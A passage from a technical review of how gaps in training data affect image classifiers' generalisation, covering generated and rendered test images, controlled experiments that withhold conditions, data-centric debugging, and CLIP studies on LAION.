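The additive model cannot represent a failure that appears only when several conditions occur together, as with the orange minivan in the snow, so it does not guide the search toward such failures. Combinatorial testing does not have this weakness. The researchers acknowledge that their search may miss a combination that is hard for different reasons from the rest.

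The study did not check its results on real photographs, which would be difficult because some of the dogs are green or blue. It used CLIP to remove any picture that matched another prompt better than its own, but this did not catch every generator failure. Nearly all the pictures of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night were cartoons, and replacing the rain with snow made the cartoons disappear. The results therefore show that the search quickly finds where this classifier fails on Stable Diffusion's pictures, but not whether the classifier also fails on photographs of dogs in those conditions.

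Newer systems apply similar feedback to vision-language models. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to write questions that another will get wrong. It produced 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and tested 11 skills that no other method in the comparison reached. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger model looks at an image and a list of known weaknesses, writes new questions, grades the answers and updates the list. Over several rounds, it found kinds of failure that were not in its starting suggestions. Both systems vary the questions, so they are better suited to finding gaps in a model's skills than visual conditions missing from a dataset. They avoid the risk of a bad picture, but the grading model can be wrong. *FailureAtlas* applies this kind of search to image generators.

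### Rendered scenes

A 3D renderer gives more exact control than a text prompt, because the object and viewing angle in each image are known. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, a framework in which the user supplies 3D models, backgrounds and a list of changes to try, such as rotation, zoom or a new texture. They tested ResNet-18 on models of 16 objects. When they gave objects the skin of a zebra, an elephant or another animal, accuracy fell by 90% to 95% on images the network had previously classified correctly. The network generally recognised a rendered orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom against one sunlit mountain background. Testing zoom or background alone would have missed this failure.

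When a coffee mug was rendered against 408 backgrounds, recognition accuracy was highest in front of skies, fields and mountains and lowest in front of buildings and interiors, even though mugs are usually indoors. This is apparently because plain backgrounds contain fewer distractions.

A rendering can be exactly controlled and still be unrealistic. ResNet-18 recognised the rendered bowl only 17.5% of the time on a plain white background and in an easy pose, compared with 84% for ImageNet's photographs of bowls. For the mug, the figures were 13.4% and 42%. Errors on those two objects in harder scenes may therefore come partly from the 3D models. Leclerc and colleagues report that the weaknesses they found also appear with physical objects. This is the right kind of check, but it has to be made for each object. Developers also need a 3D model of every object they want to test, which limits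 the method to fairly few objects.

### Turning day into night

Editing a real photograph avoids some of these problems because the objects and their positions stay the same. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) uses edited images to fill gaps in a test set. The pipeline, from a team at the software company Kitware, is for evaluators who have to choose between finished models, and it never retrains those models.

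The pipeline first looks for under-represented conditions. A model similar to CLIP gives each image one label from each of eight pairs, such as day/night and clear/rainy. The pipeline then runs k-means on the embeddings from an example classifier and measures what share of the images with each label falls into a single cluster. A high share suggests that the condition strongly affects how the classifier represents an image.

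The researchers tried this on animal photographs from camera traps and on driving scenes from BDD100K. They reduced the night images in each test set to 100, which left 964 camera-trap images and 1,100 driving images. The night labels were about 95% correct for the camera-trap images and 98% for the driving images, and night was the most tightly clustered condition in both sets. In the camera-trap set, 79% of the images labelled "night" were in one cluster, compared with 60% for the next condition, winter. The measure favours rare conditions, because a small group fits into one cluster more easily than a large one. The researchers consider this an advantage, but it means that a high score doesn't prove that a condition matters to the model. The measure also can't be calculated for a condition that has no images.

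Next, an image-to-image generator called CycleGAN-Turbo turns the day images into night images. The team trained a separate generator for each dataset because most camera-trap pictures taken at night are grey infrared images, while driving scenes at night are dark, with bright lights.

Finally, the pipeline checks whether the new images' embeddings are close to those of real night images and fill sparse areas, using the radius measure from DataEval. Adding generated night images to the camera-trap set reduced the typical radius around real night images from 3.47 to 3.12, while adding real day images reduced it only to 3.34.

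The decisive test was whether the extra images led an evaluator to the better model. For each dataset, the team trained one model on day images and another on both day and night images. The camera-trap models detected whether an animal was present and were scored by F1. The driving models detected objects and were scored by mean average precision. Higher is better for both metrics.

| Test images | Camera traps, day-only model | Camera traps, day-and-night model | Driving, day-only model | Driving, day-and-night model |
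|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real day | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.526 | 0.517 |
| Real night | 0.073 | 0.445 | 0.354 | 0.411 |
| Generated night | 0.100 | 0.452 | 0.372 | 0.411 |
| Night from the other dataset's generator | 0.282 | 0.341 | 0.366 | 0.409 |
| Original test set | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| Original plus generated night | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.403 | 0.417 |
| Original plus real night | 0.603 | 0.645 | 0.427 | 0.443 |

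On the original camera-trap test set, the day-only model was almost useless at night but still scored slightly higher than the better model, 0.705 to 0.694. Adding generated night images put the better model ahead, 0.642 to 0.591, close to the result with real night images. The ranking also reversed on the driving data, but the differences were only 0.005 and 0.014. The paper gives no margins of error and compares only one pair of models per dataset, so the driving result could be due to chance.

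Every score on generated nights was within 0.03 of the score on real nights, which answers the objection about generators more directly than a handful of matching photographs does. The result also depended on the generator. When the team used the driving generator on camera-trap images, the day-and-night model's lead was only 0.059, compared with 0.372 on real nights, because the generated images showed the wrong kind of night.

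The embedding check was less dependable. It correctly rated the driving generator as a poor match for the camera traps. But it also rated the camera-trap generator as a poor match for the driving scenes, placing its images even further from real night images than ordinary day images were. The detectors scored almost the same on these generated images as on real night images, so an evaluator who trusted the embeddings would have discarded useful test images.

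A larger limitation is that CycleGAN-Turbo was trained on real night images from each dataset's training split. An evaluator who has those images could label some of them and use them as tests. The pipeline is more useful when the night images are unlabeled, since an edited day image keeps the labels of the original. The pipeline can't produce conditions that nobody has photographed. Hashemi and colleagues considered a general image editor guided by written prompts, which would need no such training, but found that hand-written prompts gave very poor test images.

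Rain and snow were harder than night. Only 78% of the images labelled "rainy" showed rain, and 28% of the rainy images lacked that label. Real rainy scenes have umbrellas and wet roads, but the generator often did little more than darken the sky. The edited images still scored as an improvement on the embedding measures, but the team did not test whether they would help an evaluator choose the better model.

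## Training experiments that leave conditions out

Hashemi and colleagues trained one camera-trap model only on day images. It was almost useless at night, and the cause was clear because they had deliberately left night images out. Developers seldom know the cause when they find a failure in an ordinary model. They have a group of images that the model often gets wrong, and they must decide whether collecting more images like them would help.

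### Gaps in data and failures of networks

Researchers measure a trained network's generalisation ability as its accuracy on conditions they withheld from training. A network can generalise well or poorly whether or not its training dataset has a coverage gap, so there are four possible cases. The pneumothorax detector and the shape classifier trained only on orange triangles and green squares, both from earlier sections, provide examples.

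| | Recognised well | Recognised badly |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in training | Collapsed lungs with a chest drain (AUC 0.94) | Collapsed lungs without a drain (AUC 0.77) |
| Missing from training | Pink triangles (98.6% accuracy) | Green triangles (6.2% accuracy) |

At least a fifth of the pneumothorax cases had no drain, so the detector had such cases to learn from, but it still did badly on them. The green and pink triangles differ because the training set included green squares, which made green a misleading cue, but nothing pink.

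An error slice is defined without regard to the training images, so it can't show whether they cover the condition where the network fails. Untreated collapsed lungs and green triangles both qualify as error slices, and counting the training images of each separates the two cases. But a low count doesn't prove that the gap caused the failure. Night scenes, for example, might be rare in training and also too dark for any network to find the pedestrians. To isolate the effect of a gap, researchers train networks on sets that differ only in which conditions they contain.

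### Vehicles seen from only some directions

In *On the Capability of Neural Networks to Generalize to Unseen Category-Pose Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) arranged images in grids, with a row for each kind of object and a column for each viewpoint. One grid used photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, seen from six directions. Another used rendered street scenes with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle. Two more used handwritten digits, with position or size in place of viewpoint.

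In each grid, the team withheld one cell from every row and column. The training images might show a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, but never a Thunderbird from the side. The team then trained networks on more and more of the remaining cells while keeping the total number of images fixed. For the toy vehicles, this total was 70,000, so training on 18 of the 36 combinations gave about 3,900 images of each, and training on 30 gave about 2,300. For the rendered cars, the total was only 3,400.

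In all four grids, training on more combinations substantially raised accuracy on the withheld ones. It also lowered accuracy on new images of the combinations the network had seen, since each now had fewer training images. An ordinary test set, drawn at random from the same collection as the training set, would show only the drop in accuracy. A developer who used it to choose between two training sets of equal size could therefore pick the less varied one, even though a network trained on it generalises worse.

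The networks had to name both the object and the viewpoint, and the main results combine the two accuracies in a geometric mean. A network that gets 90% of objects and 40% of viewpoints right scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. The geometric mean rose consistently with the number of combinations, but object accuracy alone did not always rise. Madan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the random choice of combinations.

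Accuracy may have improved simply because some of the combinations added to the training set show the object from an angle close to the withheld one. To rule this out, the team ran a test that started with the closest viewpoints and added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the withheld combinations still rose.

Different networks trained on the same data also gave different results. Two separate networks, one for objects and one for viewpoints, did far better on withheld combinations than a single network that shared its layers between the tasks. On combinations seen in training, the shared network did as well or slightly better. Separate networks still generalised better with an eighth as many neurons as a widened shared one, so size does not explain the difference. In the grid that varied the position of digits, removing the operation that pools features from across the image near the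 end of the network reduced digit recognition on withheld combinations to the level of guessing, even though the coverage gap was the same.

The proposed mechanism involves individual neurons, the units that make up a network. A neuron helps to recognise a Thunderbird from a new angle if it responds to Thunderbirds more than to other cars and responds about equally from every side. Madan and colleagues measure these properties as

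selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest)

where *a* is the neuron's average activity for the car model it responds to most and *b* its average for the other models. The highest and lowest values are its activity for the preferred model across viewpoints, on a scale from 0 to 1. The specialisation score is the square root of selectivity times invariance.

Suppose a neuron's activity for Thunderbirds from five viewpoints is 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and its average activity for other cars is 0.1. Its selectivity and invariance are both 0.8, so its specialisation is 0.8. A second neuron has activities of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for Thunderbirds and the same 0.1 average for other cars. Its selectivity is 0.67, but its invariance is only 0.2 because it mostly detects Thunderbirds from one side, so its specialisation is 0.37.

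Specialisation, like accuracy, rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in the separate networks. A neuron in a shared network can't be both sensitive to the car model and unaffected by it, which may be why sharing lowers accuracy. But this evidence is correlational, as Madan and colleagues acknowledge, and networks may generalise in ways that the score does not measure.

### Which new orientations a network recognises

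The grids show that seeing more combinations helps, but they don't show which missing conditions a network can handle. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) examined this for rotated objects. They trained networks to tell apart 50 airplanes, 50 cars or 50 abstract block shapes. Between 10 and 40 of the 50 objects appeared in every orientation. The rest appeared in a restricted set of orientations, usually with free rotation about one axis and very little about the other two. Each training set had 200,000 images, regardless of how many objects appeared in every orientation.

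The test was to identify the partly seen objects in orientations that the training set had not shown for them. Networks succeeded, at least some of the time, on three kinds of new orientation:

- small turns away from an orientation in the training set;
- turns within the plane of the picture, as if someone had rotated the photograph;
- views with a similar silhouette, such as the back of an airplane that the network had seen only from the front.

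On the other orientations, average accuracy was at or below chance, which was 2% when all 50 objects were of one kind.

Two of these rules have simple formulas. Closeness is 1 − φ/180°, where φ is the angle between the new orientation and a seen one. The in-plane score, which measures how much the turn is in the plane of the picture, is |**c** · **e**|, where **c** and **e** are unit vectors along the camera's direction and the axis of the turn. For an airplane that the network has seen only from above, turning the picture by 90° and tipping the airplane by 90° so that its nose faces the camera both give a closeness of 0.5. But the in-plane score is 1 for the turned picture and 0 for the tipped airplane. The two views would be equal gaps in a count of missing angles, although the network is much more likely to recognise the turned picture.

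A combination of these rules correlated with the networks' accuracy across orientations at more than 0.8 in every experiment. Cooper and colleagues chose the combination's 12 adjustable numbers to maximise that correlation, so it measures how well the rules fit, not how well they would predict a new network's failures. They also used the fitted rules to divide the orientations into those that networks could and couldn't generalise to, so some of the contrast between the groups is unsurprising.

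When more of the 50 objects appeared from all sides, accuracy on the partly seen ones rose, mainly for rotations in the image plane. Fully seen airplanes even helped the network recognise a different kind of object, partly seen block shapes. The researchers think some neurons detect features that several objects share, and that seeing a feature from many angles on one object makes the neuron's response less dependent on angle, which helps the network recognise other objects with that feature. In support of this, a neuron's invariance to angle for fully seen objects was closely correlated with its invariance for partly seen ones.

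Randomly rotating the training pictures produced high accuracy on the orientations that networks could already partly handle. Rotation requires no new photographs, but it can't show views missing from the pictures, such as the underside of an airplane, so those gaps still need new images. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet did not meaningfully change the pattern. The experiments used rendered objects and fairly small networks, so larger models may behave differently.

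Studies of ready-made networks can't separate coverage gaps from poor generalisation in this way. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny tested 38 classifiers on synthetic images and found that accuracy dropped by an average of 29.5% when objects were not upright. The experimenters did not control the training images, so the drop shows a weakness but not how many examples of each pose the networks had seen.

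### More images or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) compared the effect of more training images with that of more varied ones. They used pairs of attributes, such as shape and colour, with *n* values each. In training, every value appeared with *k* values of the other attribute. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, to identify both attributes, then tested it on the combinations of values it had not seen.

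Training on more combinations greatly improved accuracy on unseen ones. With ten digits in ten colours and 60,000 training images, a network that saw 40 of the 100 combinations scored 66.0% on the other 60. A network that saw 80 combinations scored 95.1% on the remaining 20, despite having half as many images of each combination it saw. These scores average the two attributes, so a network could reach 66% by getting every colour right and only about a third of the digits. They are also somewhat inflated, because the team used test accuracy to decide which stage of training to report.

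Adding more images of the same combinations helped little. With three values per attribute, the researchers increased the number of training images fourfold, and accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on unseen combinations. But this test used *k* = 1, so each shape had only one colour. If every heart is red and every red object is a heart, nothing in the images shows whether the label "heart" refers to the shape or the colour, and more images of red hearts would not resolve this. A further experiment, on photographs of real objects, is more informative because each value appeared with two partners, which breaks the perfect link. More images still did not improve accuracy on unseen combinations.

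These results may also help explain why Ahammed and colleagues did almost no harm by removing pairs of a species and an attribute from CUB. Thousands of other pairs remained, whereas the networks that failed in the tests by Uselis and colleagues had seen few combinations.

### A theorem for ten shapes and ten colours

Uselis and colleagues also prove that, for a network with the right kind of embeddings, two partners per value are enough. The theorem assumes that the embedding of an image is a sum of separate parts:

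embedding = s(shape) + c(colour) + parts for other attributes

A linear classifier can learn to name the shape and colour of every unseen combination correctly if certain conditions hold. Each shape and each colour must have its own vector, or list of numbers, which stays the same in every combination. With ten shapes and ten colours, the 20 vectors must span 19 dimensions, which is meant to prevent a change of colour from looking like a change of shape. The training set must have the same number of images for each combination it includes, and other attributes, such as position, must vary in the same way within each combination.

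The ten-by-ten grid has 100 combinations, and the theorem needs only 20 of them. Shape 1 appears in colours 1 and 2, shape 2 in colours 2 and 3, and so on up to shape 10, which appears in colours 10 and 1. Let m(i, j) be the average embedding of shape *i* in colour *j*, leaving out the parts for other attributes, which average to the same value everywhere. Nobody has shown the network shape 1 in colour 3, but its average embedding follows from three that are known:

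m(1, 3) = m(1, 2) − m(2, 2) + m(2, 3)

Writing out the parts gives s₁ + c₂ − s₂ − c₂ + s₂ + c₃, which simplifies to s₁ + c₃. Shape 1 in colour 4 takes a chain of five averages, and no unseen combination takes more than nine. The classifier can therefore infer where all 80 unseen combinations lie.

The published proof treats the 20 averages as 20 independent equations, but only 19 are independent, because adding the same vector to every shape vector and subtracting it from every colour vector leaves every average unchanged. This does not affect the result, since the chains never use the separate vectors, and requiring the shape vectors to sum to zero removes the ambiguity.

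The choice of combinations matters as well as their number. Suppose shapes 1 to 5 appear only in colours 1 to 5, and shapes 6 to 10 only in colours 6 to 10. Each shape can still appear in two colours, but no chain of shared shapes and colours connects the two groups, so the averages don't determine what shape 1 looks like in colour 7. A developer who can collect only a few combinations should choose ones that link all the shapes and colours together.

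The assumption about embeddings is hard to meet. Uselis and colleagues found that, in networks trained from scratch, a sum of separate parts could explain more than 80% of the variation in the embeddings only when training included more than about three quarters of the combinations. The theorem guarantees perfect recognition from 20 combinations out of 100, but the actual network averaged 66.0% after training on 40. The theorem describes what a classifier could do with a network that already represents shape and colour separately, which a network trained from scratch first has to learn to do from varied images.

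### Diagnosing a real failure

Developers can't usually rebuild a dataset as a grid, but they can run a smaller version of the same experiment by adding images:

1. Collect labelled images of the suspected condition, and set some aside for testing.
2. Retrain the model with the rest added to its training set.
3. Retrain it separately with the same number of new images of the same classes but without the condition.
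4. Retrain it once more on the original images, from a new random starting point.
5. Compare all three models on the images set aside.

If adding images of the condition helps clearly more than adding other images, a shortage of such images was at least part of the cause. If both kinds help equally, the model needed more data in general. If neither helps, the developer should look for wrong labels, misleading cues, or details missing from the images. The repair tests in HiBug2 and AdaVision included a comparison like the one in step 3, but those in GH-ESD changed several training settings at once.

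In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) carried out most of this procedure on 160 difficult ImageNet classes. They started with 1,031 images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and set aside 719 other misclassified images for testing. They then collected about 950,000 pictures by searching Flickr for the class names, though many did not show the right object. For each of the 1,031 images, they selected the 46 pictures from the same class's search results whose embeddings were closest to its own. They also removed pictures that were too similar to any test image.

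They trained new networks with the selected pictures, with an equal number chosen at random from each class's results, and with the whole pool. On ImageNet's own test images for the 160 classes, accuracy fell from 62.89% to 49.22% with the whole pool, but rose to 63.91% with the random pictures and 64.62% with the selected ones. On the 719 set-aside errors, accuracy was 23.09% with the whole pool, 20.17% with the random pictures and 29.62% with the selected ones.

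The original network misclassified all of those 719 images, so it scored 0% on them by definition, which makes every retrained network look like an improvement. The images came from a set of 1,668, and the original network classified the other 949 correctly. Readers can calculate from the published percentages how many of those 949 each retrained network got wrong.

| Pictures added | Number added | Old errors corrected | New errors | Net change |
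|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 952,022 | 166 | 217 | −51 |
| Random | 47,426 | 145 | 113 | +32 |
| Selected | 47,426 | 213 | 97 | +116 |

With random pictures, the network corrected 145 errors but made 113 new ones, so the new errors offset most of the corrections. The selected pictures had a much larger net benefit. Retraining on the original images alone would probably have corrected some errors too, which is the reason for step 4. Because retraining can introduce new errors, developers should also test a repaired model on images it used to get right, as Singla and colleagues did by including the full test sets.

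The selected pictures may have done better than the random ones because they filled gaps in the training set, or because fewer of them were mislabeled, since a picture that closely resembles a king snake is likely to contain one. The second explanation is plausible because, in a separate test on everyday objects, the embeddings matched an image's class more reliably than its setting, such as snow or night. Checking the labels of both groups by hand would distinguish between the two explanations.

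The results also show why a repair should be judged on errors that weren't used to choose the new images. The new network, trained on the selected images, got 36.28% of the original 1,031 errors right, compared with 29.62% of the errors set aside.

### Bias, variance and noise

Retraining shows whether extra images helped, but a developer may want to know in advance whether collecting them is worthwhile. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the error on a group into three parts:

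error = noise + bias + variance

If we train the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of training data, and take a majority vote on every test case, variance is how often the individual models disagree with the vote. Bias is how often the vote differs from the best possible answer. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible answer, because the input doesn't contain enough information.

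For yes-or-no answers, bias, variance and noise must be weighted to add up to the total error. Suppose that for one kind of image the best answer is wrong 10% of the time, the majority vote agrees with the best answer, and 20% of the models disagree with the vote. The total error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%. Bias is 0 and variance is 20%, so noise contributes 6 percentage points rather than its full 10, because a model that departs from the best answer is sometimes right by luck. When the majority vote differs from the best answer, variance reduces the error, because the models that disagree with the vote give the best answer.

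Bias, variance and noise call for different responses. High variance in a group often means it has too few training examples, so collecting more should help. High bias suggests that the model is too simple or otherwise unsuited to the group, and more of the same data won't change that. If noise is the problem, developers need a different kind of information, which might be an infrared image for a pedestrian who is invisible in a dark photograph. When two groups have different amounts of noise, a model can't have equal errors on both unless it gets extra information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model.

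Chen and colleagues estimate the value of more data with a learning curve. They train on subsets of different sizes and fit the group's error to

error(n) = α · n^(−β) + δ

where *n* is the number of training examples from the group. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, while δ is the error that remains with unlimited data. Suppose a model gets 25% of night scenes and 25% of snow scenes wrong after training on 100 of each, and β is 0.5 for both. If α is 2 and δ is 0.05 for night, 10,000 night images would reduce the error to 7%. If α is 0.5 and δ is 0.20 for snow, 10,000 snow images would reduce it only to 20.5%. The two failures look identical at the start, but only one is worth a large collection effort.

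The paper's experiments used tables and text, not images. One model used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people narrowed the gap between men and women in the share of high earners it missed by 40%. The fitted curves suggested that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Group size was a poor guide to how well another model worked, which predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes. Its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 70.8%.

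Applying this to images is harder. Noise and bias are difficult to estimate when each input has thousands of pixels, and δ is hard to measure because the shrinking term dominates at realistic sample sizes. Training an image network many times on different subsets also takes a lot of compute.

If a condition is missing from the training set, a curve has no examples to start from. Random samples of the training set won't contain the condition either, so the models may all make the same mistake. The shape classifier's green triangles are probably an example. If every retrained network called them squares, the calculation would give high bias and low variance, and a developer might replace the network instead of adding green triangles to the training set.

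## Coverage and generalisation in models trained on web-scale data

Experimenters who train their own shape classifier know that its training images included no green triangles. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this kind of check on CLIP, because the company has not released the images it used. This matters because CLIP did far better than earlier models on unusual pictures, and it may have been trained on similar ones. One test set of such pictures, ImageNet-Sketch, contains black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. If a model trained only on ImageNet's photographs gets about 68% of new photographs right, it typically gets only about 14% of the drawings right. One of OpenAI's CLIP models got 63% of the photographs and 42% of the drawings right.

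CLIP may have generalised from photographs to drawings, or it may have learned from the many drawings on the web. The 42% measures generalisation only if CLIP's training images included no drawings. To find out which explanation is right, researchers removed selected images from LAION-400M, a public collection similar in size to CLIP's training set, and trained their own CLIP models on the rest.

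### Removing images that resemble the test

LAION-400M contains near-copies of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set, as Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). A CLIP model trained on LAION got up to 69% of the drawings with near-copies right, but only 35% of those without similar training images. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because drawings of common objects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have copies online. The team therefore removed the similar images and trained again:

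1. They removed repeated images from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training photographs.
2. For each test image, they found the ImageNet training image with the most similar CLIP embedding and noted the similarity.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

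If the ImageNet photograph closest to a test drawing of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to it, the procedure deletes every web image with a higher similarity to the drawing, including copies of it and close matches by other people. After the procedure has run on every test image, no remaining web image is closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet photograph is.

The table shows the accuracy of the retrained models. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet classes.

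| Test set used for pruning | Images removed | New photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Six test sets together | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

Without pruning, CLIP was about 36 percentage points more accurate on the drawings than an ImageNet model with similar accuracy on photographs. Pruning the similar images reduced this lead by only about five points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that a large and varied training set had helped CLIP learn more general features.

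They also noted that the method is limited, because deleting drawings of dogs that resemble a test image still leaves drawings of cats in the training set. They did not try to remove every drawing, partly because it is unclear what counts as one. A tattoo or a small sketch on an object in a photograph might count.

### Removing every drawing

A year later, an overlapping team did try this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), separating natural images from renditions such as drawings, paintings and clip art. An image counted as natural if it kept fine texture, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. Collages, pictures consisting mostly of text, and other unclear cases went into an "ambiguous" group.

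The team labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 images from standard test sets by hand, with a rough classifier suggesting labels. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION images and used 3,000 more to set strict thresholds, so that 98% of the images accepted as natural were natural. Because the thresholds were strict, the classifier accepted only 41% of the natural images. The team applied it to the 200 million LAION images to produce LAION-Natural, which has about 57 million images. They used a second classifier to produce LAION-Rendition, which has about 16 million.

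In a further set of 3,000 images, 95% of those accepted as natural were natural, so between one and three million of LAION-Natural's 57 million images may be ambiguous or renditions. Any remaining renditions would improve a model's performance on renditions, so the experiment may understate the effect of removing them all.

The team then trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million images with different numbers of renditions. They tested the models on cleaned test sets because several of the usual test sets also mixed photographs and renditions.

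| Training set | Renditions in training | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | Almost none | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random LAION images | About 4.5 to 8 million | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| Mixture | 13 million | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Mixture | 16 million | 38.58% | 42.07% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as one trained on a random sample of LAION, though it was slightly more accurate on natural images. The gap on renditions was about the same at every training set size the team tried, from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. The model trained without renditions still recognised 17.81% of them, well above chance with hundreds of classes, so it generalised to some extent.

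The first few million renditions made the most difference. A random sample with perhaps 6 million was 22 points better than LAION-Natural, and the mixture with 16 million was only another 2.5 points better. Some of the 22 points may come from ambiguous images, which make up at least a quarter of the random sample. In another experiment, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The best mixture for both kinds of image is uncertain. The paper's text recommends one to three photographs per rendition, but a figure caption has one to three renditions per photograph, so the two agree only on equal parts.

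### Why the two results are compatible

The two experiments removed different sets of images, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a challenge to the 2023 study. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their strict classifiers on the pruned 2023 training set and found that at least 6.4% of it, or about 12 million images, still consisted of renditions. Before pruning, the figure was 7.9%, or about 16 million. The pruning had therefore removed only about a quarter of the renditions that the classifiers could identify.

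In the notation that Asudeh and colleagues use to count combinations, the 2023 study reduced the coverage of patterns such as (drawing, violin) but left millions of images matching (drawing, X), where X is any object. LAION-Natural, by contrast, has almost no images matching (drawing, X).

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this distinction directly. They trained small CLIP models on a base set of mostly photographs, to which they added images in up to five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. They kept the training sets similar in size and tested every model on sketches of the same group of objects, with a list of possible answers that also included other objects.

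| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other objects on the answer list | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects not on the answer list | 27.1% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other objects on the answer list | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of objects not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

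Sketches of other objects helped only if those objects were not possible answers. Kempf and colleagues think the model otherwise learns a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of 50 objects, the model can learn that a sketch must show one of those 50, and it then misclassifies sketches of anything else.

When trained on four other styles and sketches of unrelated objects, the model reached 36.9% accuracy, which was 83% of its accuracy when trained on sketches of the tested objects. The pruned model in the 2023 study kept 89% of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and its training set also contained many styles and drawings of other objects. Kempf and colleagues suggest that it could combine what it had learned about drawings with what it had learned about each object, though they have not ruled out other explanations.

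Doodles were an exception. A model trained on doodles of some objects, along with all the other styles, recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those objects but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects. Inside the network, doodles shared fewer features with the other styles. A dataset can therefore contain many images of a condition and still not enable a model to recognise new objects under it.

Calling a condition uncovered is ambiguous without saying what was counted. A dataset with no stop signs in snow has a gap at (stop sign, snow), but it may have thousands of other snow scenes. If it does, a network has a reasonable chance of generalising to the missing combination. The chance is much worse if the dataset has no snow at all. Whether ImageNet-Sketch is "out of distribution", as it is usually described, also depends on the training set. The description is accurate for a model trained on ImageNet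 but wrong for one trained on LAION.

### Accuracy and the number of examples

Accuracy on a concept rises slowly as the number of training examples grows from none to millions. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets appear in web datasets. Most of the concepts are kinds of object, such as tench or eggnog, and others are scenes, actions and textures.

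They counted each concept in two ways. A program reduced the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and looked for the concept's name. Separately, the image-tagging model RAM++ used a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, to mark the images that showed it. The final count includes only pairs in which both the caption and the image matched, so a photograph of a tench with the caption "my best catch yet" would not count.

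Across 10 CLIP models, average accuracy on a concept was roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of its frequency *f*:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. The team found similar patterns when they searched for images by caption and when they scored the output of 24 image generators. The table gives the average accuracy (%) for concepts in each frequency band. The number in each dataset's name is its approximate size in millions of images. ViT-L/14 is a larger network than ViT-B/16.

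| Training data and network | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ViT-B/16 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

For ViT-B/16 on LAION-400M, accuracy on a concept is about six percentage points higher with each tenfold increase in its number of examples. If the relationship is causal, raising accuracy by 12 points would require increasing the number of examples from 50 to about 5,000, or from 5,000 to about 500,000.

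Accuracy on a concept depends on more than its number of training examples. A model trained on LAION-400M was more accurate on concepts with 1 to 10 examples (52.1%) than a model with the same network architecture trained on CC-12M was on concepts with 100 to 1,000 (45.7%). The hundreds of millions of other images in LAION-400M probably help, but the comparison is rough because the two bands contain different concepts.

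### Concepts with a count of zero

The larger LAION model scored 60.4% on concepts that the search never found in its training data, slightly more than on concepts with 1 to 10 examples. This may not show generalisation, because the counts of zero are unreliable. Udandarao and colleagues set a high threshold for the tagging model, which avoids false matches but misses real ones, so they left concepts with a count of zero out of their main plots.

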